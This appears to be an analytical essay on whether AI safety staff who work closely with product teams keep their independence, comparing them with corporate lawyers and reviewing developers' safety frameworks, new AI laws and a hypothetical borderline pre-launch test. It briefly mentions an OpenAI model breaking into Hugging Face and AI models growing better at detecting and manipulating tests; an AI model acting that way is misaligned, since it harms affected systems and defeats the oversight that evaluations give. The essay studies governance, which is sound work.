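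Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. The News International reports that his letter got more than 100 million views within days and that three senators with very different views on AI then backed the same bill. Coxon had worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, not on a safety team. His case is therefore weak evidence of how safety staff fare as helpers, but it shows them that leaving publicly can bring a kind of influence that years of useful work inside a company may not.

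People who leave and publish their reasons aren't typical. Staff who are happily fixing problems inside a company have no reason to write an open letter, and unhappy staff may keep quiet because of a confidentiality agreement or the value of their shares. We therefore can't use the public statements to estimate what share of safety staff find that helping works.

### The safety board at OpenAI

A safety review can also fail because a manager says that someone else has already approved an exception. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described such a case in sworn testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, relays a report by The Verge that Altman once told Murati the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. When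 a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

This is one witness's account, not a court's finding, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. If she is right, Altman claimed the legal team's approval without having it, so the team wasn't too eager to please. A company could make this harder to do by having its lawyers send any exemption directly to the safety board in writing.

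### Products that never launched

The interviews and statements include many stories of product teams ignoring these staff and some of teams listening to them, but they don't measure how much harm the staff prevented. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that technology companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so even their competitors can't learn from those decisions.

Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody put into practice. The figure doesn't show how often companies ignore auditors' recommendations, because an auditor would belong to the 80% even if a company had rejected only one minor suggestion in her whole career.

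AI developers could collect better evidence from their own release reviews. For each model, they could record what the safety staff asked for before release, what the product team changed and whether the safety staff wanted to delay or stop the release. After a few years, they could check whether safety staff who worked closely with product teams asked for less, and whether those staff got more of what they asked for.

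## What does the evidence predict for AI safety staff?

Until AI developers keep such records, the studies of lawyers and compliance officers can provide only predictions about safety staff. How well those predictions fit depends first on how much power safety staff have.

### Who approves a release

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and why the company accepts them. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company can go ahead with its plans. The officer also interprets the policy and is one of the people staff can report breaches to.

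This is close to a sign-off duty, except that the company created it and can change it. The policy doesn't specify who sets the officer's pay or who can dismiss the officer, and it doesn't forbid combining the post with a research job. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. The current policy doesn't name the officer.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decisions. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

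One OpenAI executive now holds both research and safety posts. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a July memo telling staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was Vice President of Research and Safety. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

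Glaese's dual role should help under the access argument, because safety staff can hear about a training run while researchers are still planning it. But it is a problem under the dependence argument, because she may have to delay her own research programme to deal with a danger her safety staff have found.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied on committees, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, to approve the plan for handling a model that came close to a dangerous capability. A committee can protect a member who objects, but each member may also assume that someone else has checked.

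Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets new AI laws, covers the pay of safety staff. AI developers generally pay technical employees partly in equity, and many safety staff are technical employees.

### Written limits and judgement calls

General counsels seem to stop clear violations but tolerate a good deal in grey areas. If the same is true of safety staff who help product teams, they will enforce written, checkable limits but give way on judgement calls. A researcher who can cite a numerical limit loses less goodwill by refusing to approve a model, and if she did approve one over the limit, anyone could later prove it.

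Release records would refute this prediction if they showed that helpers approved models that had clearly broken a limit, or that helpers were as strict about unclear results as colleagues who had never worked with the product team.

A recent case at OpenAI fits the first half of the prediction. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating in September and said it required stronger safeguards.

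The written limit had consequences, but another OpenAI model had just broken into Hugging Face, so the company had reason to be careful anyway. The case also shows how a company acted under public scrutiny, which is weak evidence of how a helpful researcher acts when few people are watching.

Few limits are easy to check. OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a new risk level, but its governance framework leaves the final decision to "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

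Anthropic had already partly avoided this problem by promising a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely only on a judgement about the threshold. A safety researcher can insist on such a report without first winning an argument about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Developers can also rewrite their limits. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now commits only to measures it expects to achieve alone, and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that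 Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework in the same month that Astra approached the highest level. It said the document, written mostly in 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. That may well be true, but a general counsel can't rewrite bribery law to allow a contract that would break it.

Pressure at AI developers may therefore fall more on the limits than on the staff who apply them. If so, developers will tend to loosen a limit just before a model would cross it. Limits that stay the same or become stricter at those moments would count against this prediction.

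### Shares and open-ended work

Morse and colleagues' theory of how a lawyer divides her time suggests that large equity stakes will pull safety staff away from open-ended risk work and towards product work. A researcher might spend a month looking for signs that a model hides its aims, and find nothing. Nobody could prove later that a second month would have found something. If she instead spends the month getting the model to refuse fewer harmless requests, users notice and the company may become more valuable. Compulsory tests should suffer less, because it is obvious when someone has skipped one.

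This prediction is less certain than the one about written limits, because the estimates for lawyers were imprecise and depended on which wrongdoing the researchers counted. But AI developers could test it quite well, since their employees often hold stakes of different sizes for reasons unrelated to their interests.

Suppose two safety researchers joined a company a year apart, each receiving $400,000 of shares, and the company's value tripled in between. The first researcher's shares are now worth $1.2 million and the second's are worth $400,000. A developer with many such pairs could compare how they spend their time, after adjusting for seniority. If those with the larger stakes did as much open-ended work as the others, the prediction would be wrong.

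A stock market listing would allow another test, because employees could then sell their shares easily. According to Constantin's article on the Preparedness team, OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining before a listing. If staff return to open-ended work after selling, the shares probably influenced them earlier, though some sellers may be planning to leave.

### Early warnings and the board

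If the access argument is right, safety staff who help will get information earlier. A further prediction is that this information will change decisions only where an independent board receives it. Otherwise it goes to managers who want the release, and they can decide that the problem isn't serious. The evidence from companies is suggestive at best. Aier and colleagues found that a lawyer in the boardroom helps mainly where directors are independent, but that result could be due to chance.

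At Anthropic, a researcher's criticism of a Risk Report should reach the board, but usually only after the report has been approved. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then promptly send it, with the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the directors.

The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic can also use the reports to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptable, even when it decides to proceed.

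Anthropic's staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a summary of these reports every quarter. This helps a researcher who finds that somebody skipped a test, but it is less useful to one who thinks a release is unwise even though the policy allows it, because she has no breach to report.

The prediction would be wrong if staff who worked with product teams learned of problems no earlier than other staff did, or if early warnings changed as many releases at developers whose boards never heard them as at developers whose boards did. It is probably too strong, because a chief executive who wants to know about problems will act on a warning whether or not the board hears it. A board should matter most when the chief executive has heard the warning and wants to launch anyway, so a good test would focus on those cases.

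### Who marks the test

The experiments with auditors, law students and agents suggest that people favour the side they work for, even when they try to be accurate. A safety researcher who has spent months on a product is therefore likely to read an unclear test result more favourably than an equally skilled colleague who hasn't.

A developer could test this prediction within weeks by randomly assigning new safety staff to work with a product team or apart from it, then asking both groups to judge the same results. If the groups gave similar answers, the prediction would be wrong. The developer should also look at how much individuals differ, because Hartmann and Maas found that involvement made some accountants easier to pressure and others harder.

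Safety staff can gain influence by building a test that product teams run themselves, as risk managers did with their tools. The test should keep catching problems as long as safety staff set the pass mark, but it should catch fewer if the product team starts setting it.

More models might pass after a handover simply because they have become safer. To check for this, safety staff could keep running the old version in parallel. If the same models fail both versions, the handover has done no harm.

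### Duties from outside

Black and colleagues found that companies with powerful general counsels became more cautious when the threat of lawsuits was greater. Safety staff may similarly win more arguments about dangers that the law covers. Until recently, there was hardly any law on AI dangers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the new state laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers the audits Illinois will require. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists the deadlines six companies agreed with the US government.

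| Duty | What developers have to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and respect protections for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027, and registration has opened |
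| Illinois's SB 315 | Meet similar duties and undergo an independent audit every year | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report on each model covered | A voluntary way of complying with the EU's binding AI Act |
| White House commitments | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and have minimum standards for safety controls by January 31, 2027 | Voluntary |

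New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. Developers may worry more about having to report an incident.

The White House commitments add dates to an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

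The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. At any company that has no such committee now, this would allow a before-and-after test of whether board oversight makes the company more likely to act on early warnings. The test would be rough, because the new safety teams and auditors are due at almost the same time.

The commitments don't set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Eckstein and Shapira's worry about lenient compliance advisers also applies to these auditors. Anthropic's policy sets a stricter standard for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. They must have no financial interest in the company, their revenue shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar developers, and the trust must approve the choice.

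These duties fall mainly on the company. They give a safety researcher documents she can cite, and California offers her some protection if she reports a danger, but she gains no power to delay a release.

The duties also focus on very large harms. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Safety staff should therefore gain influence over dangers of that size but little over smaller ones, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to one patient at a time. If they gained as much over both, the law would not be the explanation. OpenAI's legal department manages updates to this framework, so the company's lawyers help decide how far safety staff can rely on it.

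### Where the comparison fails

A safety researcher has no licence to lose, so she will probably give way more easily than a lawyer. But a good AI researcher can probably find another job faster than a general counsel can (Benton found one at METR), which makes refusing less frightening. This helps less if she would leave behind a lot of unvested equity.

Safety staff also have few settled rules to apply. Most of their limits come from their own employer and date from 2023 or later, while a general counsel can draw on decades of statutes and court decisions. So more of a safety researcher's work than a general counsel's falls in the grey area, where the evidence from lawyers predicts that she will give way.

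Anthropic's policy warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, a problem the general counsel doesn't have when reading page 71 of the hospital contract. Even a clear test score might then need interpretation. Some checkable limits would turn back into judgement calls, which again would make staff more likely to give way.

Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. A general counsel can object to a bribe by pointing to the fines and lawsuits her employer would face, but a safety researcher may have to ask managers to delay a product to protect strangers. Her position should be weakest when nobody could trace the harm to the developer. The Hugging Face break-in was easy to trace, and OpenAI now accepts about 20% more computing work to monitor its most capable training runs.

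The last difference could help safety staff hold firm. They may share the company's mission more than a company lawyer does, and someone who took the job to prevent disasters has a strong reason to speak up about a dangerous fault.

But the mission can also be a reason to release. Anthropic argues in its policy that if responsible developers paused alone, they would lose their ability to do safety research. A researcher who believes this can sincerely approve a model they have doubts about for the sake of safety. A compliance officer has no similar reason to approve a bribe, since nobody thinks paying one will reduce bribery. Sharing the mission should therefore make safety staff more likely to insist that particular faults be fixed, but less likely to oppose the release itself.

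### An unclear result before a launch

Suppose a developer is about to launch an AI model for chemistry laboratories. One of its safety researchers has spent a year improving how the model decides which requests to refuse. The model now refuses 3% of harmless questions, down from 12%, and the product manager is grateful to her. Over lunch a month ago, he mentioned that the model seemed easier to talk out of a refusal in long conversations. A reviewer who had little contact with the product team might never have heard this.

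Company policy allows the model to answer no more than 1% of dangerous requests. On Wednesday the researcher tries 100 dangerous requests in long conversations, and the model answers three. The product manager asks her to approve Friday's launch.

Three answers out of 100 looks like a breach, though a model whose true rate is 1%, within the limit, would give three or more in a test of this size about 8% of the time by chance. The product manager then points out that one of the three answers is in every chemistry textbook. Without that answer, two remain, and the same model would give two or more 26% of the time, so one decision about a borderline answer makes the result look unremarkable.

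The policy didn't specify how many requests to test or who decides borderline cases, so it was less checkable than it looked. The evidence predicts that she is more likely to approve the launch than a colleague who first saw the model on Wednesday. She wants her year's work to have succeeded, she likes the product manager and she may own shares. She may sincerely think that the textbook answer shouldn't count.

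Her closeness to the product could also make her stricter. The remark over lunch gives her more reason to suspect a real weakness than the test alone would, and she may be the only reviewer who knows about the remark.

She could offer to test 1,000 requests by Tuesday. A model that answers 1% of them would give about 10 dangerous answers, and one that answers 3% would give about 30. If she sets the limit at 20 before she starts, she will rarely confuse the two. She could also ask someone outside the product team to judge the borderline answers. The product manager would lose two working days but know when to expect a decision.

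The company would do better to have someone else give the final approval, because otherwise she is judging her own work. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide, and at OpenAI, the leadership would decide after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. She would still write the report they read. If she leaves out the textbook answer and the conversation over lunch, they will see two dangerous answers out of 100 and have little reason to wait until Tuesday.
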